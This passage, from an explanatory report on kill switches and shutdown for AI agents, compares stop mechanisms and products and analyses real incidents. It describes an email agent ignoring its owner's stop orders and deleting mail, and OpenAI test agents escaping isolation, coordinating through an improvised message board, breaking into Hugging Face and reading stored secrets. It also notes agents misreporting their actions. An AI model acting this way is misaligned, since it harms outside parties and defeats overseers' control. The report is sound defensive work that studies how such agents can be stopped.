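Recursive shutdown needs the least preparation, but it fails if the operator begins by killing the parent, since a process killed by force can't send any signals. Relaying the stop also adds points of failure. Suppose the refund agent has ten sub-agents, each of those has ten more, and one stop signal in a hundred fails at random. If every agent relays the signal, about 2.1 of the 110 sub-agents keep running on average, compared with about 1.1 if a controller outside the agents signals each one directly. The controller should block the creation of new agents before it sends any signals, or a sub-agent could start another during the shutdown. Direct signalling also works regardless of whether a sub-agent would willingly pass on a stop, which is a question for corrigibility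 theory.

Kubernetes can remove some sub-agents automatically. Deleting the parent agent's record normally removes any sub-agents whose pods list it as their owner, just as deleting a Deployment normally removes its pods.

A time limit on each sub-agent works without a shutdown signal or a list of running agents, so it also stops orphans that the operator doesn't know about. With a 30-minute limit, an orphan can run for at most another 30 minutes. But if each new sub-agent gets its own 30 minutes, an agent can start a successor just before its time runs out, and the chain can continue indefinitely. A sub-agent should therefore inherit its parent's deadline. The limit also ends healthy jobs that take longer than expected.

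Caps reduce the damage while the operator looks for a better way to stop the agents. Five sub-agents that each pay one refund every ten seconds can pay at most 30 a minute. The original mailing came from a single agent, so a cap on the number of agents alone would have done little about it, but a cap on requests per minute would have slowed it considerably.

### Coordinated shutdown in evaluations

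Lu developed the idea of keeping records for evaluations, the tests that researchers run on AI systems, often before release. Evaluators sometimes deliberately relax safeguards to see what an agent will do, so they need a reliable way to stop the agent that is separate from those safeguards.

In the proposed design, the test environment records every task an agent starts, schedules or delegates, and the permissions involved. When a stopping condition is met, a controller uses these records to cancel the tasks, disable the schedules and revoke access. This applies to the agents that help run the test as well as the agent under test. The controller also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If another agent has already acted on those instructions, the controller may have to stop that agent too. The agents must not be able to edit the records or the controls.

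When records are incomplete, operators must choose between possibly leaving something running and stopping more than necessary. Evaluators can usually accept interrupting unrelated tests, but a shop with a recall in progress has more to lose from an interruption, as with the shared payment worker. If a service has to keep running, Lu recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

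Evaluators may also delay the stop if an agent escapes an inner barrier but is still inside the outer one, because they can learn from what it does next. Lu would end the test once the activity could affect real people or systems, exceeds the agreed limits, or becomes too hard to monitor. A shop has no comparable reason to wait, since the agent's actions already affect its customers. Lu presents this as a design pattern and reports no tests of it.

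### Effects that a shutdown can't undo

None of these measures recovers a refund that has already reached the wrong customer. Zhu and Wang treat reversing such effects as a separate job that needs its own authorisation, and a shop should decide in advance who has that authorisation. Once the operator has revoked all the refund agent's credentials, the agent can't release the vans it reserved, so a member of staff needs independent access to the courier's system.

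Disclosed information is even harder to deal with. If the refund agent sent the full customer list to the courier's agent, the shop can ask the courier to delete it, but shutting down the shop's own agents won't remove the courier's copy. Lu concludes that evaluators should concentrate on preventing such effects from leaving the test environment. For the shop, that means checking payments and disclosures before they go out.

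## Kill-switch designs and what each one stops

The shop's gate is already a kind of kill switch, because a program that can block a single payment before it goes out can also block every payment. Most products called kill switches cut the agent off somewhere else, such as at the model or on the network. Which parts of the agent keep running depends on where the switch cuts it off.

### Seven places to cut

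The delays in this table are estimates from how each mechanism works, not measurements.

| Where the switch cuts | How it works | Likely delay | What keeps running | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own loop | The harness checks an outside flag before each step | The rest of the current step | Sub-agents and queued work | A fresh copy that doesn't check the flag |
| The orchestrator | An operator sets the number of copies to zero | Up to the grace period, 30 seconds by default | Work already with other services, and agents outside the Deployment | Self-heal, an autoscaler or failover to another region |
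| The network | A firewall drops the agent's traffic | Under a second once the rule arrives | The process, and anything it does on its own machine | A replacement copy at an address the rule doesn't cover |
| The tool gateway | A program between the agent and its tools refuses each action | None for the next action | The model, the harness and any tool that bypasses the gateway | Failover to a second gateway without the block |
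| The credentials | The issuer revokes the agent's tokens or stops renewing them | From none to the token's remaining lifetime | The process, and work that services have accepted | Automatic issue of new tokens to a restarted copy |
| The model provider or model gateway | It rejects the agent's requests to the model | None for the next model call | Tool calls the harness already has | Automatic switching to another model |
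| The hardware | Someone cuts the machine's power, or a separate processor blocks its traffic | Seconds for power, milliseconds claimed for the processor | Copies on other machines | Automatic replacement of the machine |

At minute three of the original refund mailing, none of the seven designs would have stopped any emails, because the mail service already had all 3,000. A tool gateway that passed emails on one at a time, at the mail service's pace, would still have been holding 2,100 of them at that point. A switch is most useful close to the effect, downstream of any place where work can pile up.

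The simplest option is a check inside the loop. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, starts with a simulated agent that calls a paid tool five times a second and never marks its task as finished. He then adds an outside flag, a step limit, a spending limit, a pause for human approval and a circuit breaker for persistent loops. With a limit of 50 steps, the loop ends after about ten seconds.

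His motivating case is a much-repeated account of a research system with four agents. It ran for eleven days and passed every health check while two of the agents sent messages back and forth, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 invoice arrived. If the spending was steady, it came to about $178 an hour, so a $500 ceiling would have ended the run in under three hours. A ceiling works without anyone detecting the problem or deciding what to do. But it doesn't stop harm that costs little to carry out. The refund agent's 20 seconds of work would have fitted inside almost any budget.

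Xage Security describes software that runs on BlueField, an NVIDIA processor that handles a server's network traffic, and checks each connection against a policy. Approved connections then pass to a hardware switch for speed, so an emergency block has to withdraw existing approvals as well as refuse new ones. Blocking the network doesn't stop the agent from deleting files on its own machine.

Palo Alto Networks' *Reinventing Security for the Agentic NVIDIA AI Factory* describes a gateway that governs tool calls, model access and external connections through one set of policies. This would combine the controls in three rows of the table, which is convenient in an emergency, but a faulty gateway could interrupt every agent in the company.

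At the credential level, the security company CrowdStrike offers a service that grants access when an agent needs it and withdraws it afterwards. CrowdStrike says the service revokes access "before damage is done" if its monitoring detects misuse. That claim is untested, and it can't hold for services that check tokens offline.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "legal kill switch" that would withdraw an agent's authority to act. A registry would tie each agent to a legally responsible person, and software would check the agent's authority each time it acts. The paper argues that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent capable of unforeseeable harm without some way to limit and revoke its authority. The architecture still needs empirical validation, which the paper lists among its open questions.

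### What the products on sale do

Several companies began selling agent kill switches in 2026. Most of what follows comes from these companies, and their figures for speed and coverage are untested.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects business systems, sells a feature called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can stop a single request, a session, one running agent or all of a customer's agents. MuleSoft contrasts this with shutting down the runtime, which also takes healthy agents offline. The switch blocks the agent at all of the company's model proxies, which pass requests to AI models. Neighbouring agents also reject the blocked agent's requests.

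MuleSoft says this makes alternate routes, cached instructions and automatic retries "completely inert". That is plausible for anything that has to pass through a MuleSoft proxy. But a harness that already has an instruction and its own password for the mail service can carry out the instruction without going through a proxy. A buyer should also ask whether the block still applies when Kubernetes restarts a quarantined agent under a new name.

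A single Restore command returns the agent to the exact state it had before the stop. MuleSoft argues that operators will act sooner if a mistaken stop causes only seconds of downtime, which is a good argument when the alarm is false. Restoring the exact state is less suitable in one of MuleSoft's own examples, an agent misled by prompt injection (text planted in something the agent reads and written to pass as instructions), because it would presumably restore the planted text too.

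CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. According to the company's press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its network access. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that at launch, the feature only blocked an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway. The company planned to add termination on the device "soon", without giving a date, and was still developing controls for cloud systems, identities and browsers.

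CrowdStrike (2026) summarises the product as control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. In September, CrowdStrike described the gateway feature as "pre-beta". At launch, the kill switch would have left a process running without a model, though a customer who read only the headlines might expect it to end the process.

SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) describes CrowdStrike's wider product, Falcon Guardian, as finding the agents on a company's devices and shutting down those that the security team hasn't approved. This helps against an agent that an employee installed without permission, but not against the refund agent, which would be on the approved list.

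NVIDIA's design puts the switch on separate hardware. NVIDIA (2026) argues that an agent's safety controls should be independent of the agent, and compares this to web browsers, which became safe by no longer trusting the code in web pages. One of the two layers in its Open Agent Safety Platform is OpenShell, open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment with limited access to the machine. In *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) explains that a supervisor beside each sandbox checks outgoing requests against a policy.

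The other layer, Sentry, is optional and runs on a BlueField-4 processor. In NVIDIA's own server systems, this processor sits on the machine's only path to the model. An agent that took over the main processor's operating system would still have to get its traffic past Sentry. This is an advantage over a check inside the harness, which such an agent could remove.

NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine or stop an agent in milliseconds. That figure covers only the propagation part of halt time. If the refund agent sends its emails individually, and the operator still needs 170 seconds to notice the problem and decide, replacing a 10-second kill with an instant one prevents 50 of the 900 wrong emails. Sentry could prevent many more by acting on its own, but only when the agent does something its policy forbids, and the refund agent is supposed to email customers about refunds.

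### Stop messages and renewed permission

With a conventional kill switch, the operator sends a "stop" message, and the agent keeps running until the message reaches it or something that controls it. Under a lease, the agent shuts down if it stops receiving renewals, so a broken connection halts it too.

If the network is healthy, an operator still has to decide to stop the refund agent and make the service that issues leases stop renewing its lease. But the operator has to reach only that service, instead of every copy of the agent on every machine. If the service automatically renews a lease whenever an agent requests it, renewal confirms only that the agent can reach the service, and the refund agent would keep its lease throughout the wrong mailing. The service should at least check a record of stopped agents before renewing.

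A stop message needs the connection only during an emergency, while a lease needs it continuously. A lease service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and any outage longer than the lease halts every agent that depends on the service.

Random network errors are a smaller problem. With a 30-second lease renewed every ten seconds, an agent stops only after missing three renewals in a row. If one in a thousand renewals fails, independently of the others, a given agent will stop for this reason about once in 300 years. A team that wants fewer needless stops should therefore make the lease service more reliable before lengthening the leases.

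Many systems can use both a stop message, for speed, and a lease, to stop the copies that the message doesn't reach. The harness should enforce the lease, and so should a gateway or receiving service, since an agent might be able to edit its own harness.

### Chips that need an operating licence

The same idea could apply to the chips that run AI models. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed building a security module into AI chips. The module would let a chip run only with approved firmware and, where regulators required it, a valid operating licence. A regulator could disable a smuggled chip by declining to renew its licence.

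Nearly three years later, this is still a proposal, and no major chipmaker sells AI chips that depend on such a licence. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, concerned the narrower feature of verifying a chip's location. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have any. Sentry is consistent with his position because it is an optional product that customers use themselves, whereas a licence would give a government control over hardware that others had bought.

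A chip licence would be a very blunt way to stop one agent. The chips that run the refund agent's model probably serve many other customers, who would also lose service, and the provider might move the agent's requests to another data centre. Licences make more sense for shutting down a whole data centre that is running something it shouldn't.

### Failing open and failing closed

A kill switch "fails open" if the agent may keep running when the switch breaks or loses contact with the service that controls it, and "fails closed" if the agent must stop. Stop messages fail open by nature, and leases fail closed.

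Failing closed is easy to get wrong in code. Hemingway recommends it, but in his first example the agent runs if the kill setting is missing. The example also stores the setting in an environment variable, a value that a program receives when it starts. Once the program is running, code inside it can change that value, but an operator normally can't change it from outside. Hemingway says a production system should use an outside data store instead, which solves the second problem. The developer would still have to reverse the default so that the agent stops when it gets no answer.

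The same question applies to the commercial gateways. If one of MuleSoft's proxies loses contact with the console where the operator pressed the kill switch, it must either pass requests on or refuse them. A buyer can find out which it does by disconnecting a proxy during a trial.

Payments and emails should fail closed, because a late refund is easier to fix than a wrong one, while product searches could fail open. Machines that move are harder to stop safely, and robotics organisations are among those working with NVIDIA's platform, according to Mascellino. A robot arm that loses power while holding a heavy load may drop it, so the designer has to define a safe condition, such as having the load lowered, that the machine can reach after the agent has lost control.

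### The price of a needless stop

An operator who stops an agent at an arbitrary moment may leave a transaction half finished. Suppose the refund agent has to pay a customer and then mark the order as refunded. If the operator stops it between the two steps, the customer has the money but the order isn't marked as refunded, so the next agent may pay the customer again. Unless the payment service rejects duplicates, staff have to compare the payment and order records before anything restarts.

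Other services may also depend on the agent. The warehouse may hold returned goods until the agent confirms a refund, so its shelves would fill up while the agent is off. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and says organisations need a plan for one. The shop's plan could be as simple as a list of urgent refunds that two members of staff can pay by hand.

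Even a fully reversible stop causes problems if it lasts long enough. By the time an operator restores the agent to its earlier state, its tokens may have expired and the courier may have given the agent's reserved vans to someone else. The agent should recheck such facts before it resumes.

### When the risk justifies a stop

These harms lead to a rule for when to stop the agent. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is misbehaving. Let *C* be the harm caused by a needless stop, and let *H* be the harm that stopping a misbehaving agent would prevent, minus the disruption the stop would cause.

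- If the operator stops the agent, the stop is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*.
- If the operator lets it run, it does avoidable harm with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *p* × *H*.

Stopping is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, and therefore:

*stop when p > C / (C + H)*

With *C* at $50,000 and *H* at $5 million, the threshold is 50,000 / 5,050,000, or about 1%, so the operator should stop an agent even if it is 98% likely to be healthy. Many people would find this hard to do, because the $50,000 loss is certain and will be reported, while the $5 million loss is still hypothetical. A team can make it easier by agreeing on the threshold beforehand and promising not to blame anyone who follows it.

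*H* is the harm that the switch can still prevent, which may be much less than the total. A switch that can prevent more harm therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence. If 90% of the $5 million is already in another company's queue, killing the agent saves only $500,000 and the threshold rises to about 9%. An operator who can also empty the queue should act at 1%.

The rule also depends on how often the monitor is wrong. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of the bad runs but also flags 1% of the healthy ones. In a million runs, it raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the probability that a flagged run is bad is just under 1%, almost exactly at the threshold. Stopping at every alarm would cost about $500 million in needless stops and avoid about $495 million in harm.

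In this example, halving the false alarms would save $250 million, while catching the one bad run the monitor misses would save at most $5 million. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common when misbehaviour is rare. The team could also reduce the cost of each false alarm.

### Throttle, pause, quarantine and stop

A cheaper first response lowers both *C* and the threshold. If a short pause costs $1,000 and still avoids the full $5 million, it is worth doing at any probability above 0.02%. Pausing at each of the 9,999 false alarms would cost about $10 million, compared with $500 million for full stops.

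There are several steps an operator can take before ending the agent altogether:

| Response | What happens to the refund agent | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | It sends one email every ten seconds instead of five a second | The evidence is weak and each action does little harm |
| Pause | It takes no new steps but keeps its state | Someone can investigate within minutes |
| Quarantine | It stays in memory but can't reach tools, models or other agents | Investigators need to examine it |
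| Stop | Its processes end and its authority lapses | The evidence is strong, or nobody can contain it otherwise |

The throttled agent sends 12 emails during a two-minute investigation instead of 600. Twelve actions can still do serious harm if each is a large payment, so a team should choose its response based on what the agent can do as well as how suspicious it looks.

Some products already support graduated responses. TrendAI's *Driving Security at the Speed of AI Agents with NVIDIA DOCA* lists blocking a single file, quarantining a workload's data, isolating one customer from the others, and a read-only mode for activity that is "suspicious but not confirmed". Read-only mode seems especially useful for agents, because much of their work is looking things up. It doesn't prevent harm from reading, such as an agent collecting customer records it shouldn't have.

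CrowdStrike takes a simpler view of the final step. Its chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, told CNBC that killing a process at the root is "very binary" (Subin, 2026, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*). A simple choice is easier to make under pressure, but if a complete stop is the only option, operators will tend to wait for stronger evidence before using it.

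Gentler responses are also risky because nobody may follow up, and a throttled agent can still do a lot of harm over a weekend. Each response should have a time limit, after which the system moves to the next stricter one unless a person intervenes. The shop might throttle the agent automatically, pause it after two minutes without a reply, and withdraw its credentials after ten.

### Access, misuse and drills

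The kill switch must still work when the agent's own systems fail. If the kill command runs on the same cluster as the agent, an overloaded cluster may delay it. If the operator signs in through an identity service that the incident has disabled, the command may never run. A separate account on a separate network avoids these problems, as long as somebody regularly checks that its password still works. The agent must have no access to this account.

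An attacker who gains control of the switch can shut the business down without touching anything else. An attacker could also try to trigger false alarms until the operators turn the monitor off. The shop can limit the damage by letting one person pause a single agent but requiring two people to stop every agent. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a mistaken restart can resume the harm. According to Subin, CrowdStrike's switch requires a human decision both to cut an agent off and to reinstate it.

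A record of who used the switch helps to deter misuse. MuleSoft says its version logs who intervened, at what scope and when. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry would break the chain and reveal the tampering. The log doesn't prevent an unauthorised stop.

MuleSoft also advises customers to define a soft stop and a hard stop for each important agent, and to practise killing and restoring an agent that isn't in live use. That is sensible, but a test agent without a queue, sub-agents or an autoscaler will be much easier to stop than the real one. The shop's drill should include a queue, sub-agents and an autoscaler, send the emails to test addresses, and measure the time until the last email leaves the mail service.

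A few successful drills are weak evidence that a kill switch is reliable. A switch that fails one time in 20 has about a 60% chance of passing ten drills in a row. To be 95% confident that a switch fails less than 1% of the time, a team needs about 300 independent drills without a failure. Automated tests could reach that number for the technical parts. Drills with human operators are too slow for this, but they can expose an expired password or an operator who doesn't know which record to change.

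### Containment and the critics' case

Some critics consider kill switches a distraction and prefer containment, which means limiting beforehand what an agent can reach and how much it can do. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) says in its summary, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." The case for preferring containment is strong, because a kill switch works only after someone has detected the problem, and an agent can do most of its harm before then. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner whom Slashdot quotes, calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" and says its effectiveness depends on how quickly somebody detects the behaviour, which systems the switch covers, and whether an attacker has compromised it.

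Critics also say, according to Subin's summary for CNBC, that an emergency stop is too complicated to build across many systems and data centres. This is a fair objection to a single button that stops everything. The shop would have to set replica counts in two regions, empty a mail queue, cancel sub-agents and wait for tokens to expire. It can combine those steps in one script, but the script covers only the systems that somebody remembered to include.

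But containment can't prevent the harm an agent does through its permitted work. The refund agent needs permission to email customers, and every wrong email went through an approved channel. Containment can also fail. NVIDIA built its platform after several leading AI companies reported that agents had broken out of the environments meant to hold them and in some cases had misreported what they did. An operator who discovers such an escape still needs a way to stop the agent.

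Most of the switches in the table are also containment barriers. For example, a tool gateway normally limits which actions an agent can take, and in an emergency the operator can stop the agent by changing the policy to block all actions. If a team builds the barrier first, it can add the switch to it later.

The damage is roughly the number of harmful actions per minute multiplied by the time taken to halt the agent. A rate limit reduces the first, and a kill switch reduces the second. Suppose the refund agent sends emails individually and the shop can use the switch to stop it after three minutes. With only the switch, 900 customers get the wrong email. With only a limit of 100 emails an hour, 100 customers get it in the first hour and 2,400 within a day. With both, at most 100 customers get it.

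## How agents were stopped in real incidents

Published accounts of three incidents are detailed enough to show what caused the delay between the first misbehaviour and the stop. A personal email agent ran for minutes, a trading program without AI ran for 45 minutes, and a large group of OpenAI agents ran for days. Most of the delay came from late detection, unclear authority and poor stop controls, and very little came from automatic restarts.

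### An email agent that ignored typed orders

Summer Yue, a Meta director, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it kept deleting her email. She had first tried it with similar instructions on a test list much smaller than her real inbox, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

The inbox's size probably mattered, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the harness condenses the earlier conversation, a process called context compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* links the deletions to this process. The condensed version apparently left out the instruction to ask first, so a feature meant to keep the agent running may have removed the safeguard.

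That doesn't explain why the agent ignored Yue's stop orders, which were new messages. Entrepreneur's *Why Executives Are Suddenly Very Nervous About Autonomous AI*, an opinion piece that relays Business Insider's reporting, quotes two of them: "Stop Openclaw" and "Do not do that". The harness doesn't seem to have treated the orders as commands. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote in the post that Ahmed quotes.

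Nearly all the delay therefore came from getting the stop command to the agent, and hardly any from noticing the problem or having the authority to act. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent restarted after she ended its process at the computer. A stop button on her phone that acted on the harness would have avoided most of the delay.

Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists an attempted deletion, while Entrepreneur's contributor writes that Yue lost valuable data. The agent later apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but that promise is no more of a safeguard than Yue's original instruction was.

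### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading software that failed at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 ran on several servers and acted faster than staff could follow, as a fleet of AI agents can, although it did not use AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market. A technician missed the eighth, which still had a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on that old function. When orders with that setting arrived after the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started the old function. It was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but a change in 2005 had cut it off from the count of filled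 shares, so it kept trading. Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

Staff looked for the fault while the servers went on trading. At one point they rolled the seven updated servers back to the previous version of the code, a standard way to recover from a bad update. But the old function was still on those servers, so incoming orders now triggered it on all eight servers instead of one.

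Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the faulty trading began, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident. Disconnecting all eight servers from the market would have stopped the trading whichever code was at fault, but someone had to be willing to do that before anyone understood the problem.

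An automatic cut-off could have acted faster than people did. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but hadn't connected it to any control on the firm's overall exposure. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a cut-off at the limit would have triggered almost at once.

Responders spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the system while it was running, and a recovery technique made each remaining minute more expensive. Automatic restarts did not contribute to the delay.

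### Early signs at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but between 11 and 13 July hundreds of them broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier points at which staff noticed something wrong. Together with Hugging Face's response, they make five occasions on which somebody could have stopped the agents or did stop some of them:

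| When | Who noticed | Response | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response didn't learn how significant this was | The agents' use of the shared service |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop | The run, until a shared service failed on 4 July |
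| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the failure | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it | Cybersecurity evaluations, which resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's security team | It cut off the agents' access | The agents still running at OpenAI |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool raised an alert | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs | Other work with the same family of models, some of it until 29 July |

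The shared service was Artifactory, from which agents could install software packages. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists evidence, found later, that OpenAI agents were also affecting outside systems, making about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June.

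The July response focused on rebuilding the service, which wiped the message board and closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator access. Three early attempts to reach the internet through the new copy failed. But agents got through at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the new copy came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, according to the technical report. They had a new message board the same day.

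OpenAI restored a clean service and then reconnected it to the same kind of agent. The company notes that the agents behind the new board had been trained while the first board existed. Wiping the board couldn't remove anything the model had learned from that training.

People, not an orchestrator, restarted the evaluations, without fully understanding why the service had failed. 80,000 Hours reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called the decision to continue testing "reckless", and that two other members of Congress cited the incident when they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The criticism is fair, but the people responding on 5 July lacked information that their colleagues had held since May.

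### How separate runs continued one another's work

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts on OpenAI's premises. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack.

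Each agent's run ended when it used up its limited budget, and normally its unfinished work would have ended too. But the agent that started the new board wrote up its findings for a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent took over the research and assigned work to hundreds of others. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to the second agent.

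Notes on the board also survived container resets, which returned an agent to an earlier state, so some agents backed up their notes there. The board therefore did much of what a Temporal event history does for a workflow, although nobody had designed it to. An operator can close a workflow's history, but nobody at OpenAI could close this record until they knew it existed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents could "pick up where others left off". Ending a single run would have stopped one agent but left its results available to the others.

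At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the researchers' analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were no longer active. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents, because two batches with different start times ended together and no agent in them had discussed running out of budget. They don't know what the process was, and OpenAI's table of key events has no entry for it.

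Activity fell sharply after the halt, but the remaining agents continued the attack and copied private source code from Hugging Face almost a day later. The halt had removed most of the workers and all the main coordinators, but the board still held the credentials and methods they had shared.

The effect lasted even longer inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate evaluation found material left over from the earlier runs and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. To end the effort, OpenAI had to stop ExploitGym, block it from launching again and close the shared record by disabling 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. It did all three only from 19 July onwards.

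### Hugging Face's lockout on 13 July

Hugging Face couldn't shut down OpenAI's agents and didn't know whose they were. It could only block them from its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security signals. It then revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and fixed the flaws that had let the agents in.

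noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the first recorded action as 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last as 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That is about 108 hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. On those figures, detection took about 60 hours and the response about 48.

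The intrusion happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that part of the delay came from reaching the right person. Much of the remaining delay was probably spent finding every credential and machine the agents had used, since missing one could have let them back in.

The agents reacted to the lockout much as software reacts to an outage. Wijk and colleagues quote one that received an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another told the board that its credential no longer worked. The advantage of a fence is that the receiving system enforces it, so the block held however the agents interpreted it. But the agents could still try something else, and from 13 July some turned to OpenAI's own systems.

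### OpenAI's alert and first stopped runs

OpenAI learned of the intrusion at Hugging Face when Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led responders to begin stopping runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of the machines that ran Artifactory. Responders did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July.

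How the delay divides up depends on when the clock starts:

- From the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data, at 04:38 on 11 July, to the first stopped runs was 205 hours. About 199 of these, or 97%, passed before the alert.
- From the alert of 27 June, the delay was 22 days. Staff had already traced that alert to an ExploitGym run, so the weakness was in the decision.
- From the late-May observations, it was nearly eight weeks. Some staff knew about the behaviour, but the knowledge didn't reach the people who led the July response.

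The second and third measures are more revealing, because better monitoring alone wouldn't have helped if staff had again judged that the run could continue. But monitoring was also poor. Stephen Casper of Harvard said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the test appeared to be "not particularly well monitored". OpenAI later confirmed that the monitors it used to read many other agents' reasoning had not covered these evaluations.

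The shutdown continued after the first runs were stopped. An administrator account that an agent had created lasted until 00:55 on 20 July. OpenAI reported that all work with the model family was shut down by 23 July, and it stopped training and running the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. It then found one more little-used version and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI doesn't attribute any of this to software that restarted the agents. The last part of the delay seems to have come from the need to find everything that used the model.

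Resilience tooling therefore explains little of how long the agents ran before they were first stopped. It contributed indirectly, because a shared service kept the agents' notes between runs and the effort to restore that service gave them somewhere to resume.

### OpenAI's new rules for stopping and restarting

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. Responders can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

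On 27 June, on-call staff decided that the evidence didn't justify stopping the run. The new rule requires a pause unless someone can show that the alert is false, which nobody could have done in June because the alert was genuine. Pausing an evaluation also causes little disruption, since no customers are waiting. If the rule had applied on 19 July and the alert had paged someone at once, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

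However, the rule might not have covered either alert. OpenAI describes the rule as applying to severe alerts from monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and both alerts came from a conventional security tool. The company is still developing the scale that will determine the response each signal requires.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But after studying the incident, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform on a new kind of behaviour.

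Other changes address the slow shutdown. OpenAI is building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent, or task, which would help with the inventory problem. It is also working on ending evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond. OpenAI ultimately wants fully automated shutdown for severe cases, but it didn't have this when it published these plans in August 2026.

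OpenAI is also setting out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The power to approve restarts may matter more, because OpenAI had already stopped the agents once, on 5 July. Whoever approves the next restart will need to know what other teams have seen, including observations nobody has yet classed as an incident.

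## What corrigibility theory asks of an agent, and how current models behave

The people who stopped the agents in these incidents got no help from the agents themselves. Corrigibility theory studies how to build agents that would help, or at least wouldn't interfere. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions that a corrigible agent must meet:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
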